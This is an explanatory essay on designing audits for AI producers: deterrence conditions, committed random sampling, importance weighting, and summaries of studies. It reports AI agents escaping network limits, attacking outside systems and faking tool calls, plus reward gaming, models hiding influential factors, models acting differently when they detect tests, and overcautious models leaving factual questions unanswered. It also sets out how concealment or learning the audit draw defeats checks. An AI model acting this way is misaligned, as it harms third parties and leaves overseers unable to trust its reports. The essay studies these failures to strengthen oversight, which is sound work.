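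Both proposals work only if the producer cares about the consequences, which the overseer cannot assume. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) starts from this problem. In its setup, a designer commits to a schedule of rewards without knowing the agent's preferences, capabilities or information. The ministry can likewise write "penalty: 9" into the instructions, but it cannot tell how much weight the model gives that penalty.

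Losing future work is a more natural penalty for a deployed producer, though a slow one. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers an overseer who reviews tasks in blocks of *n* and restricts the agent if any task shows a fault. In one example each task has a 40% chance of revealing the deviation, and the threat can outweigh a gain of up to

δⁿ × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) × (what the agent loses if restricted),

where δ is the factor by which the agent discounts each period of delay. If δ is 0.9, reviewing after every task outweighs a gain of 36% of the loss. Waiting for three tasks raises this to 57%, because the overseer has more evidence. Waiting for ten lowers it to 35%, because the penalty comes so late.

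### Why the overseer has to commit to a rate

So far the audit probability has been fixed. If the ministry instead decides each time whether a check is worth half a day, it is playing what game theorists call the inspection game, and heavier penalties no longer have the effect one would expect.

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *L* the cost to the ministry of a gamed claim that gets through, and *g* the share of claims that the producer games. A check pays for itself on average only if *g* × *d* × *L* is at least *c*. If gaming is rarer than that, the ministry stops checking, and gaming pays again. If it is more common, the ministry checks everything, and with a sufficient penalty gaming stops paying. The only stable point is where both sides are indifferent:

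*g* = *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*) and *p* = *G* ÷ (*d* × (*G* + *P*)).

The penalty appears only in the formula for auditing. Say a check takes half a day, detection is 80%, and a gamed claim that gets through loses the ministry two and a half working weeks. The producer then games 5% of its claims, or two in a memo of 40. With a penalty of 9, the ministry checks 12.5% of claims. Raising the penalty to 19 cuts checks to 6.25% of claims, and the producer still games 5%. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out this paradox in 1989. To reduce gaming, the ministry would have to make checks quicker or more accurate, or care more about the errors that get through.

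The paradox disappears if the ministry binds itself to a rate. Once it will check five claims in 40 whatever it has found before, a penalty slightly above 9 makes honesty the better choice for every claim, and a heavier penalty really does allow fewer checks. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, build this into their model by having the overseer commit to an audit policy before the agents choose what to report. (A softer version of the paradox survives if the overseer keeps the fines, since each check then has a second payoff. Nobody collects the points that a model loses in training.)

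Committing to an audit rate is easy in a training run, where one line of the program sets it, but hard in a ministry, especially once the checks are working. After a year of clean memos, each check looks like half a day wasted, and anyone who proposes cutting them can cite the clean record. A contract that fixes the rate helps, as does giving the budget for checks to someone who cannot spend it on anything else. The auditor also needs a reason to do the work properly, which is why *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies deterrence theory to the auditing system as well as to the system it audits.

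### Rare heavy fines or frequent light ones

An overseer who commits to a rate of checking must also choose that rate. The condition seems to favor checking one claim in a thousand and setting the penalty at 1,249. The economist Gary Becker made the general argument about crime in 1968: if offenders weigh only the expected punishment, a state can save on detection by catching few of them and fining those few heavily. Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that research on crime gives more support to the certainty of punishment as a deterrent than to its severity, but people discount, misjudge and gamble in ways that a training program does not.

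Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by training a producer, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, to answer general prompts. A small scorer built on the same model supplied the reward, and the average of two much larger scorers stood in for true quality. They call the amount by which the small scorer's score exceeds that average "rent", because the answer has not earned it.

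With probability *p*, an answer went to audit. An answer that escaped kept its cheap score, and an audited one received

careful score − *F* × (rent above a tolerance),

where *F* sets the size of the fine and the tolerance is the level of rent that only a tenth of the model's answers exceeded before this training. An audited answer therefore always loses its unearned reward, like a taxpayer who has to pay the tax due, and pays a fine only if the excess is large. Three conditions kept *p* × *F* at 1: audits of 2% of answers with a fine of 50 per unit, 5% with 20, and 20% with 5. Wang and colleagues chose that product after short pilot runs, in which smaller expected fines closed only 17–20% of the gap in rent between no auditing and full auditing, and this one closed 44%.

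Audits feed the careful score into training, so that score is no longer a neutral measure of the result. Wang and colleagues had two Gemma 4 models, which come from a different model family, compare the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before this training, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives the average win rate, with the standard deviation across two or three training runs, and the share of the gain in cheap score that did not appear in the careful score.

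| Condition | Answers audited | Fine per unit | Win rate | Unearned share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | none | 66.6% ± 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% ± 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% ± 1.9 | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% ± 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% ± 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% ± 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Every answer, no fine | 100% | 0 | 75.7% ± 0.9 | −0.26 |

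With the expected fine held constant, a tenfold rise in audit probability added 3.9 percentage points to the win rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). The effect was nearly the same with each judge alone, at 3.8 points (0.9 to 6.6) and 4.1 points (1.0 to 7.5). Under a rule Wang and colleagues set in advance, this result counts in favour of certainty. Support for Becker's prediction would have required an interval entirely within 3 points of zero.

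The rare, severe audits halved the unearned share of the gain, but the judges hardly preferred the result to a model trained without audits, and the careful score barely moved (1.72 standard deviations against 1.67). The fines made the model give up unearned points without replacing them with many earned ones, so an overseer who tracked only the amount of gaming would have overestimated how well the audits worked.

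Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Each update scores an answer by comparing its reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The lowest score was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with frequent mild penalties and −28.7 with rare severe ones, so a few unlucky answers dominated the updates they appeared in. This effect arises from how the model learns, so it is little evidence of how a deployed model would weigh a small chance of a large penalty. A training method that damped extreme rewards might bring the result closer to Becker's.

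More audits could also improve the model without deterring gaming, because the careful score replaces the quick one more often. Auditing 5% of answers at random and only taking back the unearned reward added 1.4 points, while the same audits with a fine added 4.3, so the fine seems to account for most of the gain at that rate. But the experiment had no control without a fine at 20%, where the replacement happens four times as often. The middle condition also varied a good deal between runs, and most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%. The experiment gives good reason to avoid very rare audits, but much less reason to prefer 20% to 5%.

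Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the lightweight scorer rated it well above a second lightweight scorer from another family. They had the highest win rate of any partial audit, but they also used more audits than planned. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of answers, but the two scorers' ratings diverged as the model changed, and the rate rose to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, targeting added 0.26 points and random auditing at 5% added 0.28. Without adjusting for the number of audits, targeting's win rate was 2.3 points higher than that of random auditing at 5%, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3. Unlike the win rate, the careful score showed no improvement from targeting over no auditing (1.67 in both cases).

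A rule with a threshold also gives the producer a reason to stay just below it. Tax economists look for evasion by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just under a point where the rules get stricter, a pattern they call bunching. Wang and colleagues looked for bunching in the disagreement between the two scorers. They found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1% (−1.1% to 1.3%). The interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero. If the model was learning to evade audits, it had made little progress, since the share of answers that triggered an audit was rising.

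Remedies that took less compute did worse than doing nothing. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two low-compute scores lowered it to 61.4%.

These results come from one small model and one scorer, and the "audit" was another model's opinion of a whole answer, which is very different from an expert reading a trial. The study also did not test whether audits reduce invented answers, the outcome most relevant to a ministry. Wang and colleagues asked their unaudited models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, and found that training with this scorer without audits raised the share of invented answers from 83% to 97%. They did not ask the audited models these questions.

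### Using audits to redirect training

A fine changes the model's reward, but an overseer can also use audit findings to adjust the training update directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each answer. It first proves that the overseer needs information from outside the training run. Everything the run records, including the prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters, looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, because only the verdicts affect training. No adjustment based on that record alone can therefore guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones.

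The remedy starts with accepted answers that an audit found to be wrong and computes the change in the model's parameters that would make them less likely. It then removes whatever part of that change would slow the rise in overall acceptance. As long as the check accepts every correct answer, probability taken from the wrong answers then has to go to the correct ones. Without this second step, the correction initially suppressed correct and wrong answers together in a simulated choice problem.

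Moya and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The automatic check tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The correction raised the share of correct answers to 97.2% when audits covered every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they covered only a random quarter of them.

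That is a far larger effect than Wang and colleagues saw, and the task explains much of it. The model could cheat in only one way, so auditing a quarter of the cases revealed the pattern in all of them. The audits were always right, and the model had already seen correct solutions before the experiment. A memo can go wrong in many ways, and examples are scarcer. If 5% of claims were false and the ministry's expert checked an eighth of all claims, detecting 80% of the false ones checked, the expert would find an average of one false claim in every five memos.

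The simulations also suggest starting early. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, training improved correctness throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning. When gaming is already common, more of the rewarded examples involve gaming, which helps it spread.

### When people know that an audit is coming

Neither experiment involves a producer that expects an audit and thinks about it. The best evidence on how such a producer behaves comes from people. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken described a field experiment in just over 600 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. Villages chosen at random learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from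 the finished roads to estimate what had gone into them, and Olken compared the estimated cost with each village's accounts. The share of spending that had gone missing was about 28% in the other villages and about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

The announcement reduced the losses, but most of the money that would have gone missing still did. When an audit is certain, the deterrence condition reduces to *d* × (*G* + *P*) ≥ *G*, which can fail if auditors struggle to prove wrongdoing or if the penalties are small when they do. The auditors mostly documented faulty procedure, which is much easier to prove than theft. Officials' relatives also got more of the paid work on the road in audited villages. Officials seem to have shifted some of their gains to a form that the audit was less likely to punish, much as Wang and Huang's theorem about unmeasured effort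 would suggest.

Olken's experiment made audits more certain without making the penalties lighter, so it does not settle Becker's question. The result also does not carry over directly to AI systems. A village head has neighbours, a reputation and perhaps an election to consider, while an AI producer's response to being told "an expert will check five of your claims" depends only on its training.

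### Producers that can hide what they did

Expecting an audit can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to exploit particular flaws and submit the answer strings they found by doing so. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that many agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means but kept attacking other systems. A published description of the test had led them to expect a check on how they got the answers, and they were looking for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. According to an investigation cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering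 with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls.

Gans and Holden model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. The provider, the company that trains and runs the agent, commits to choosing among evaluators at random and sets the penalties. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent, whatever its preferences, if evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn before acting whether it faces an audit, and the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary, even if that means going beyond taking back the reward for the task.

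Concealment changes the deterrence condition because the agent picks whichever form of gaming suits it best. Let *S* be everything the producer loses on exposure, so that *S* = *G* + *P*. The required audit probability is then

*p* = (1 ÷ *S*) × the largest value of (gain − cost of concealment) ÷ (detection rate after concealment).

In the memo, *S* is 10. Open gaming has a gain of 1 and a detection rate of 0.8, which gives 1 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.125, the same five checks as before. Suppose the producer can give up 0.2 of the gain to make a plausible but invented worksheet that lowers the expert's detection rate to 0.4. Gaming with the worksheet gives 0.8 ÷ 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.2, so the ministry needs eight checks. If the producer could remove every trace by giving up 0.5, it would keep a gain of 0.5 with no chance of detection, and no number of checks or size of penalty would deter it.

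More auditing can even lower the share of violators that the overseer catches. For example, gaming might be worth 3 to a producer that can use the same worksheet and faces the same total loss of 10. When the ministry checks 4% of claims, the worksheet is not worth using, and a gamed claim has a 3.2% chance of exposure. When the ministry checks 6%, the worksheet becomes worth using, and the chance of exposure falls to 2.4%. The producer games in both cases, but a ministry that counted its catches would conclude that the extra checks had reduced gaming.

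Heavy penalties are also less effective if the agent can learn the draw. Suppose the producer can find out, at a cost of 0.1, whether the expert will check a particular claim. It then games only when the claim won't be checked, so it is never penalised. With a gain of 1, gaming is worthwhile on average unless the ministry checks at least 90% of claims, whatever the penalty. Gans and Holden conclude that the rare, severe audits Becker's argument favours are the most vulnerable to this tactic. Wang and colleagues also found such audits weak, for a different reason.

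In the Hugging Face case, Gans and Holden find that evidence of the main violation survived attempts to alter the record, but the other two conditions were not met. The worst the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only their credit for the task, and no OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks they discussed. An honest agent would have earned nothing on those tasks, so in the memo's terms *P* was zero and cheating could not leave the agent worse off. Agents that thought they had already lost their credit had no reason to stop. Because OpenAI had set the grader in advance, the agents could also gain by finding out how it worked. This is a theoretical reading of one incident. Gans and Holden also accept that a stated penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its options, so a penalty "as large as necessary" works only if training makes it affect the agent's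 choices.

Where evidence is easy to erase, they recommend reducing what the agent gains from a violation, for instance by giving credit for stopping. The ministry could award half a point when the producer writes that it could not verify the shelf life. Gaming would then have to earn more than 0.5 points on average, instead of more than 0, to be worthwhile. With five checks and 80% detection, the penalty needed falls from 9 to 4. However, the producer might stop trying to find answers. One scorer that Wang and colleagues studied rewarded displays of diligence, and the models trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The ministry would therefore have to spot-check the admissions too, by asking the expert to ring the manufacturer and find out whether the answer was available to anyone who asked.

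## Making checks impossible to anticipate

Deterrence fails for any claim that the producer knows nobody will check. The ministry's five checks give an average audit probability of 12.5%, but the deterrence condition has to hold for each claim separately. If the ministry's expert never rings manufacturers, and the producer has learned this from training or past audits, the shelf-life claim has an audit probability of zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter a false one.

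An audit can be unpredictable because the producer doesn't know which claims the overseer will check, what the criteria are, or that it is being tested. The choice of claims is the easiest to keep secret. If the overseer draws the sample after the producer has finished, the selection can't leak during the writing because nobody knows it yet. Secret criteria already exist at that point, and the producer can learn something about them from every score. A disguised test is even harder to keep secret, because the producer can examine the test itself for signs that it is artificial.

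### Committing before the draw

The procedure that keeps the choice of claims unpredictable, commit-then-sample, has five steps.

1. The overseer publishes the rules: how it counts claims, what share it will check, where the random numbers will come from and how they pick out claims.
2. The producer submits its final text with a numbered list of claims. The overseer stores a copy that neither side can alter, or publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits a single character.
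3. Only then does the overseer draw the sample, using a source that neither side can influence, such as that evening's national lottery numbers.
4. The overseer records the time of submission, the random numbers and the chosen claims, so that anyone can repeat the selection.
5. The expert checks those claims in the stored version and records the verdicts before the producer can revise anything.

The rules must be set first because an overseer who chose the random source afterwards could pick one that selected easy claims. Without the record, the minister would have only the expert's word that the choice was random.

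A submission has to be final, with no second attempt after a failure. The flawed memo passes five checks 76% of the time. If the producer could resubmit it unchanged after a failure and get a new draw of checks, it would pass within two attempts 94% of the time.

The procedure works even if the producer knows the audit rate, the rules and the expert's name. While it writes, every claim still has a 12.5% chance of being checked, and the deterrence condition already assumes that the producer knows this figure.

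The producer can still lower each claim's chance of being checked by listing more claims. With five checks, that chance is 12.5% for a list of 40 claims and 6.25% for a list of 80. Checking one in eight claims instead of a fixed number removes this advantage, but the ministry then has to do more checks on long memos.

### Why disguised tests are fragile

Instead of checking real memos, the ministry could ask for a memo on an invented epidemic, with questions whose right answers it already knows, which would take little time to mark. But the result would be evidence of the quality of the producer's ordinary work only if the producer treated the exercise like ordinary work.

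Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

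A model can consider that it might be being tested without believing it or acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's documentation. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and in 43% of them a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

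An OpenAI study suggests that models can behave worse in a test than in real work, even when they often recognize the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

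The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because a warning can look like such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real work, so the test could still rank the models, though it gave a poor estimate of how often each would fail.

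OpenAI warns that a test environment one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even simulations built from real conversations. Overseers may not notice when this happens. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

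Mistaking a real situation for a test is more dangerous than the reverse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. An overseer who relies on models being unsure what is real has to account for this mistake too.

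Commit-then-sample needs no disguise, because the expert checks the same memo that the minister will use. A producer that suspects an audit will be right every time, but this doesn't help it choose which claims to game. This holds only if the ministry samples real work. If it checks memos during a trial period and then stops, the producer only has to tell the trial from ordinary use, which is the same weakness that disguised tests have. Announcing checks may also lead producers to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's finding that agents wrote markedly less of theirs when told that a monitor was watching, which is another reason for the ministry to require a list of precise claims.

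Invented cases are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, some failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary work or too serious for an overseer to wait for.

### Random checks and the claims that matter most

If an expert checks five of a memo's 40 claims, chosen uniformly at random, the cost figure goes unchecked seven times in eight, though the whole recommendation may depend on it. If the expert always checks the five most important claims instead, the producer can game the other 35 without risk of being caught. Importance-weighted sampling is a compromise that can select any claim but selects important ones more often.

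Weighting can also deter gaming with far fewer checks. Suppose the producer gains 3 from gaming any of the four claims that carry the recommendation and 0.5 from gaming any of the other 36. For a gain *G*, a penalty *P* and a detection rate *d*, the audit probability needed is *G* ÷ (*d* × (*G* + *P*)). With a penalty of 9 and 80% detection, that is 31% for each of the four claims and 6.6% for each of the rest, or 3.6 checks on average. A uniform draw would need to audit all 40 claims at the 31% rate, which takes 12.5 checks on average.

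All this depends on knowing which claims are important. The producer knows the memo best, so the ministry might ask it to rate them.

### When the producer rates importance

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the overseer uses such ratings to decide what to check. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. The overseer tests a rating by changing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. For the memo, this would mean reworking the recommendation with several other shelf lives.

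Each checked rating loses points equal to the squared difference between the rating and the measured influence. This adapts the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1. If *r* is the rating, *t* the true influence and *n* the number of changes tried, the expected loss from a check is

(*r* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*) ÷ *n*.

The second term is noise from trying only a few changes, and the producer cannot affect it. So the honest rating has the lowest loss if the ratings don't influence what the overseer checks.

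If the overseer checks factors in proportion to the producer's ratings, a factor rated zero is never checked. An honest producer loses points to noise whenever the overseer checks an uncertain factor. Because checks can only subtract points, a producer that rates every factor zero avoids all checks and loses nothing.

A bonus for completeness replaces this problem with the opposite one. If the producer receives a bonus *B* for every checked factor it called important, then rating an irrelevant factor at *r* yields *B* − *r*² per check. This is positive for any rating between zero and √*B*, so the producer now exaggerates factors that had no influence.

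Zhang and colleagues recommend a mixed rule. With *b* checks, *m* factors and a share α of the checks set aside, the audit probability of factor *j* is

*pⱼ* = α × *b* ÷ *m* + (1 − α) × *b* × *rⱼ* ÷ (sum of all ratings).

The first term is a report-independent floor, a minimum audit probability that nothing the producer writes can lower. (The floor can also give some factors more weight than others, as long as the overseer sets the weights. If the formula gives more than 1, it means the expected number of checks.)

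Suppose the memo's recommendation rests on ten assumptions. Four of them would reverse it in half of the plausible variations, and six never would. The expert makes five checks and tries three variations in each. The formulas then give these expected losses:

| Share of checks that ignore the ratings | Loss if all ratings are honest | Loss if all ratings are zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 0 |
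| 10% | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Here the share has to exceed 45% for honesty to do better than total silence. Zhang and colleagues found that 10% was enough in almost all of their test cases. The difference probably comes from noise, which disappears when a factor always or never changes the answer. In the four cases they describe in full, every measured influence was exactly 0 or 1. More thorough checks also lower the memo's threshold, which falls to 20% with ten variations instead of three.

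Their theorem compares honesty only with total silence. In their numerical tests, honesty also beat partial distortions once the floor reached 10%. But this does not hold for every set of influences. In the memo, even with a share of 50%, a producer that rates each of the six irrelevant assumptions at 0.1 reduces its expected loss by about 9%, because its false ratings draw checks away from the noisy assumptions.

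The overseer can remove this incentive by adding an estimate of the noise, *D*(1 − *D*) ÷ (*n* − 1), back to each score, where *D* is the measured influence. Honest ratings then lose nothing on average, every misstatement loses points, and any floor above zero makes honest rating the best strategy.

### What the models did

Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, school arithmetic, questions that draw on several documents, and yes-or-no questions that need several facts. The researchers then calculated what a perfectly rational agent would report, given the influences they had measured.

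When checks were in proportion to the ratings, the agent hid 36.9% of all factors by rating them zero. The other 63.1% counted as honest. Those factors probably had no influence, which would make zero the right rating, because the agent inflated exactly the same share under the bonus. If so, it hid every factor that did have influence. When checks ignored the ratings, every rating was honest, and with a 10% floor about 98% were. Two other scoring rules gave similar results.

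The real models did not always choose the report with the highest expected reward. They almost always did when they saw a table of the expected reward for each possible report, hiding everything under proportional checks and reporting honestly under independent ones. This shows little more than that they can read a table. When they saw only a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even where it had the highest expected reward. Over repeated rounds with feedback, proportional checks moved the models towards hiding, more clearly in the two strongest. Training could produce the same strategy without any reasoning about the rule, but the experiments did not train a model.

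A floor also catches ratings that are wrong for no strategic reason. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had failed the maths part of an interview and John had excelled, and it answered that John was good at maths. Changing the candidates' identity changed the answer, but the model had rated the influence of identity at zero, even though nobody had given it a reason to hide this. Proportional checks would never have found the error, because they skip any factor rated zero.

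### Who should judge importance

The ministry should decide for itself what is important, as far as possible before it reads the memo. It can list what the decision depends on, such as the drug's effect, price, shelf life and likely demand, and give more weight to claims about those subjects. The producer then can't lower a claim's weight by wording it modestly. But the list will miss any argument the ministry did not foresee.

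A separate AI system could rate the claims after submission and catch unexpected arguments, but a producer trained against its ratings could learn to present a crucial claim as an aside. A fixed cut-off would also encourage producers to keep their claims' ratings just below it. The most objective method is to assume a claim is false and check whether the recommendation still holds, but doing this by hand for all 40 claims takes too long. None of these methods is reliable enough to justify giving any claim zero chance of being audited.

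The minimum chance of being checked also has to be higher for claims than for ratings. If the producer can use persuasion to lower a claim's chance of being checked to the minimum, the deterrence condition has to hold at that minimum. Setting aside 10% of five checks and spreading them evenly over the 40 claims gives each claim a 1.25% chance of being checked. At 80% detection, this raises the penalty needed from 9 to 99. Setting aside half of the checks lowers it to 19.

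Letting a report influence the checks can still make sense. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) analyses courses in which students grade each other's work as good or bad and a teaching assistant regrades some of it. A student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the grade and agrees with it. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, graders who make the effort are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times as much to a grader as avoiding the effort.

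A lazy student in that course would call everything good and usually be right. If the assistant checks all grades at the same rate, he or she has to regrade half of the assignments to make effort worthwhile for students. If the rate can depend on the grade, the formulas in Zarkoob and colleagues give check rates of only about 10% for "good" grades and 29% for "bad" ones. With three students per assignment, the share of assignments the assistant has to regrade falls from 50% to 18%.

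The conclusions are opposite because a check has different consequences for the person or system being checked. The students can earn a reward only when they are checked, so checking the rarer grade more often makes it worth reporting. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues criticise, a check can only take points away. The peer-grading result is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that the instructor knows how common good work is and how accurate the graders are, and that students don't care which grade the work receives. A ministry knows much less about its producer. Even so, the optimal scheme checks both grades at least some of the time.

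### When the producer can try the check first

Selecting claims at random after submission helps little if the producer can run the same check beforehand. Suppose a memo contains ten false claims and the checker can recognise eight of them. A producer with access to the checker removes those eight and submits the memo with the other two still in it. The memo has improved, but the overseer's check will now find no errors however many claims it covers, because it can't recognise the two that remain.

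Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested this with an AI agent that designs small prediction programs and explains its choices. If the agent said a piece of data was important, an automatic verifier removed it, retrained the program and checked whether accuracy fell. In one condition, the agent could try up to four such removals before submitting each design, and it used 3.1 to 3.9 on average. The experiment covered six tasks, with three runs per condition.

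On four tasks, agents with access made fewer claims and a larger share of their claims passed, which is what filtering would produce. Most of the changes were small, and only two were larger than the differences between identical runs of the system. The number of claims per design fell from 25.6 to 14.8 on an artificial dataset called Madelon, and the pass rate rose from 40% to 50% on a credit-scoring task.

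Lee and colleagues also measured how much accuracy depended on the agent's stated reasons, testing on data it had not used. On the credit task this score fell from 0.034 to 0.016, but an overseer who saw only the pass rate would have recorded an improvement. The score also fell by half or more on two other tasks, though with wide variation between runs, and hardly changed on the remaining three. Part of the decline may come from the scoring method, which capped the score for designs using ten or fewer pieces of data. The cap applied to all the final credit designs made with access and none of those made without access. For these reasons, and because the study tested only one model, the results are better evidence that filtering happens than of how much harm it does.

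Giving the verifier more influence had no comparable effect. When Lee and colleagues raised its weight in the agent's objective until its influence was more than a hundred times the usual level, the agent did not start making fewer claims. It did cut them by 18–35% on four tasks when told to. But its feedback never included the number of claims, and it had at most 38 attempts, so an agent trained for longer might well learn to make fewer.

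The ministry can let the producer use any drafting tools, including another AI checker, and withhold its own expert's verdicts until the text is final. This preserves the value of the expert's check, except for errors that both the expert and the AI checker miss. Lee and colleagues did not test this kind of arrangement.

### Unpredictability in financial auditing

Financial auditors work under a similar rule. AS 2301, the PCAOB's standard on responding to the risk of misstatement, requires auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable from year to year. They can test accounts that would normally seem too small or too safe to test, pick items outside the usual range, change the timing of tests, arrive unannounced or visit different branches. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, has a similar requirement, on the grounds that staff who know the usual procedures can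 hide fraud more easily.

Under both standards, the company knows it will be audited every year. Auditors themselves decide which amounts are large enough to matter, and they concentrate on the accounts they consider riskiest. Testing a few items that this approach would skip serves the same purpose as the report-independent floor in Zhang and colleagues' mixed rule.

But the standards do not require a random draw or a minimum probability of checking each item, so an auditor could comply by visiting one unexpected warehouse. That may be enough to unsettle a finance department that sees the auditors once a year. A producer in training, however, may go through thousands of audits, and if the overseer's choices follow any pattern, training can reward gaming in whatever the overseer tends not to check.

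## Hidden and changing criteria

Criteria are harder to keep secret than a sample of claims, but the ministry can still keep the producer unsure which criteria will count. The producer never sees undisclosed criteria. Drawn criteria come from a pool the producer may know. For example, the auditor might mark ten points from a published list of 30, picking them afresh each time. Rewritten criteria are new or reworded ones that the overseer introduces after seeing how the producer satisfies the old ones.

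The effect of a hidden criterion also depends on how the overseer uses its marks. If the marks feed into training or decide which draft reaches the minister, the criterion acts as a reward, and training can teach a producer to game a reward it has never read. If the overseer uses the marks only to judge how far to trust the process score, training doesn't push the producer to game the criterion, but the marks don't improve the memos either.

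### Drawing from a known list

Suppose a checklist has *n* criteria of equal weight, and let *s*ₖ be 1 if the memo meets criterion *k* and 0 if it does not. The full score is the share of criteria met. Now the auditor draws *m* criteria at random and scores the memo on those alone. Each criterion has a chance of *m*/*n* of being in the draw, and if the memo meets it, it then adds 1/*m* to the score. The average score over all possible draws is therefore

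(*m*/*n*) × (1/*m*) × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*,

which is the full score. For example, if a memo meets eight of ten criteria and the auditor draws four, it scores 1 a third of the time, 0.75 slightly more than half of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The average is 0.8.

A risk-neutral producer, one that cares only about its average score, should therefore write the same memo whether the auditor marks all ten criteria or a random four. Any trick that raises its average score when all ten are marked also raises it when four are. This does not apply to spot-checks, because they carry a penalty, while a randomly drawn checklist only withholds the point for a criterion the memo fails.

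If the criteria have unequal weights and the auditor divides by the weight of those drawn, the average score can shift. The ministry's checklist has five criteria worth between one and three points each. If the auditor drew one at a time, all five would count equally, and the memo with two errors would average 0.8, the same as the corrected draft that leaves out the objection. That is better than scoring the memo 0.9 and the draft 0.8, but the ministry could get the same result openly by giving the criteria equal weights.

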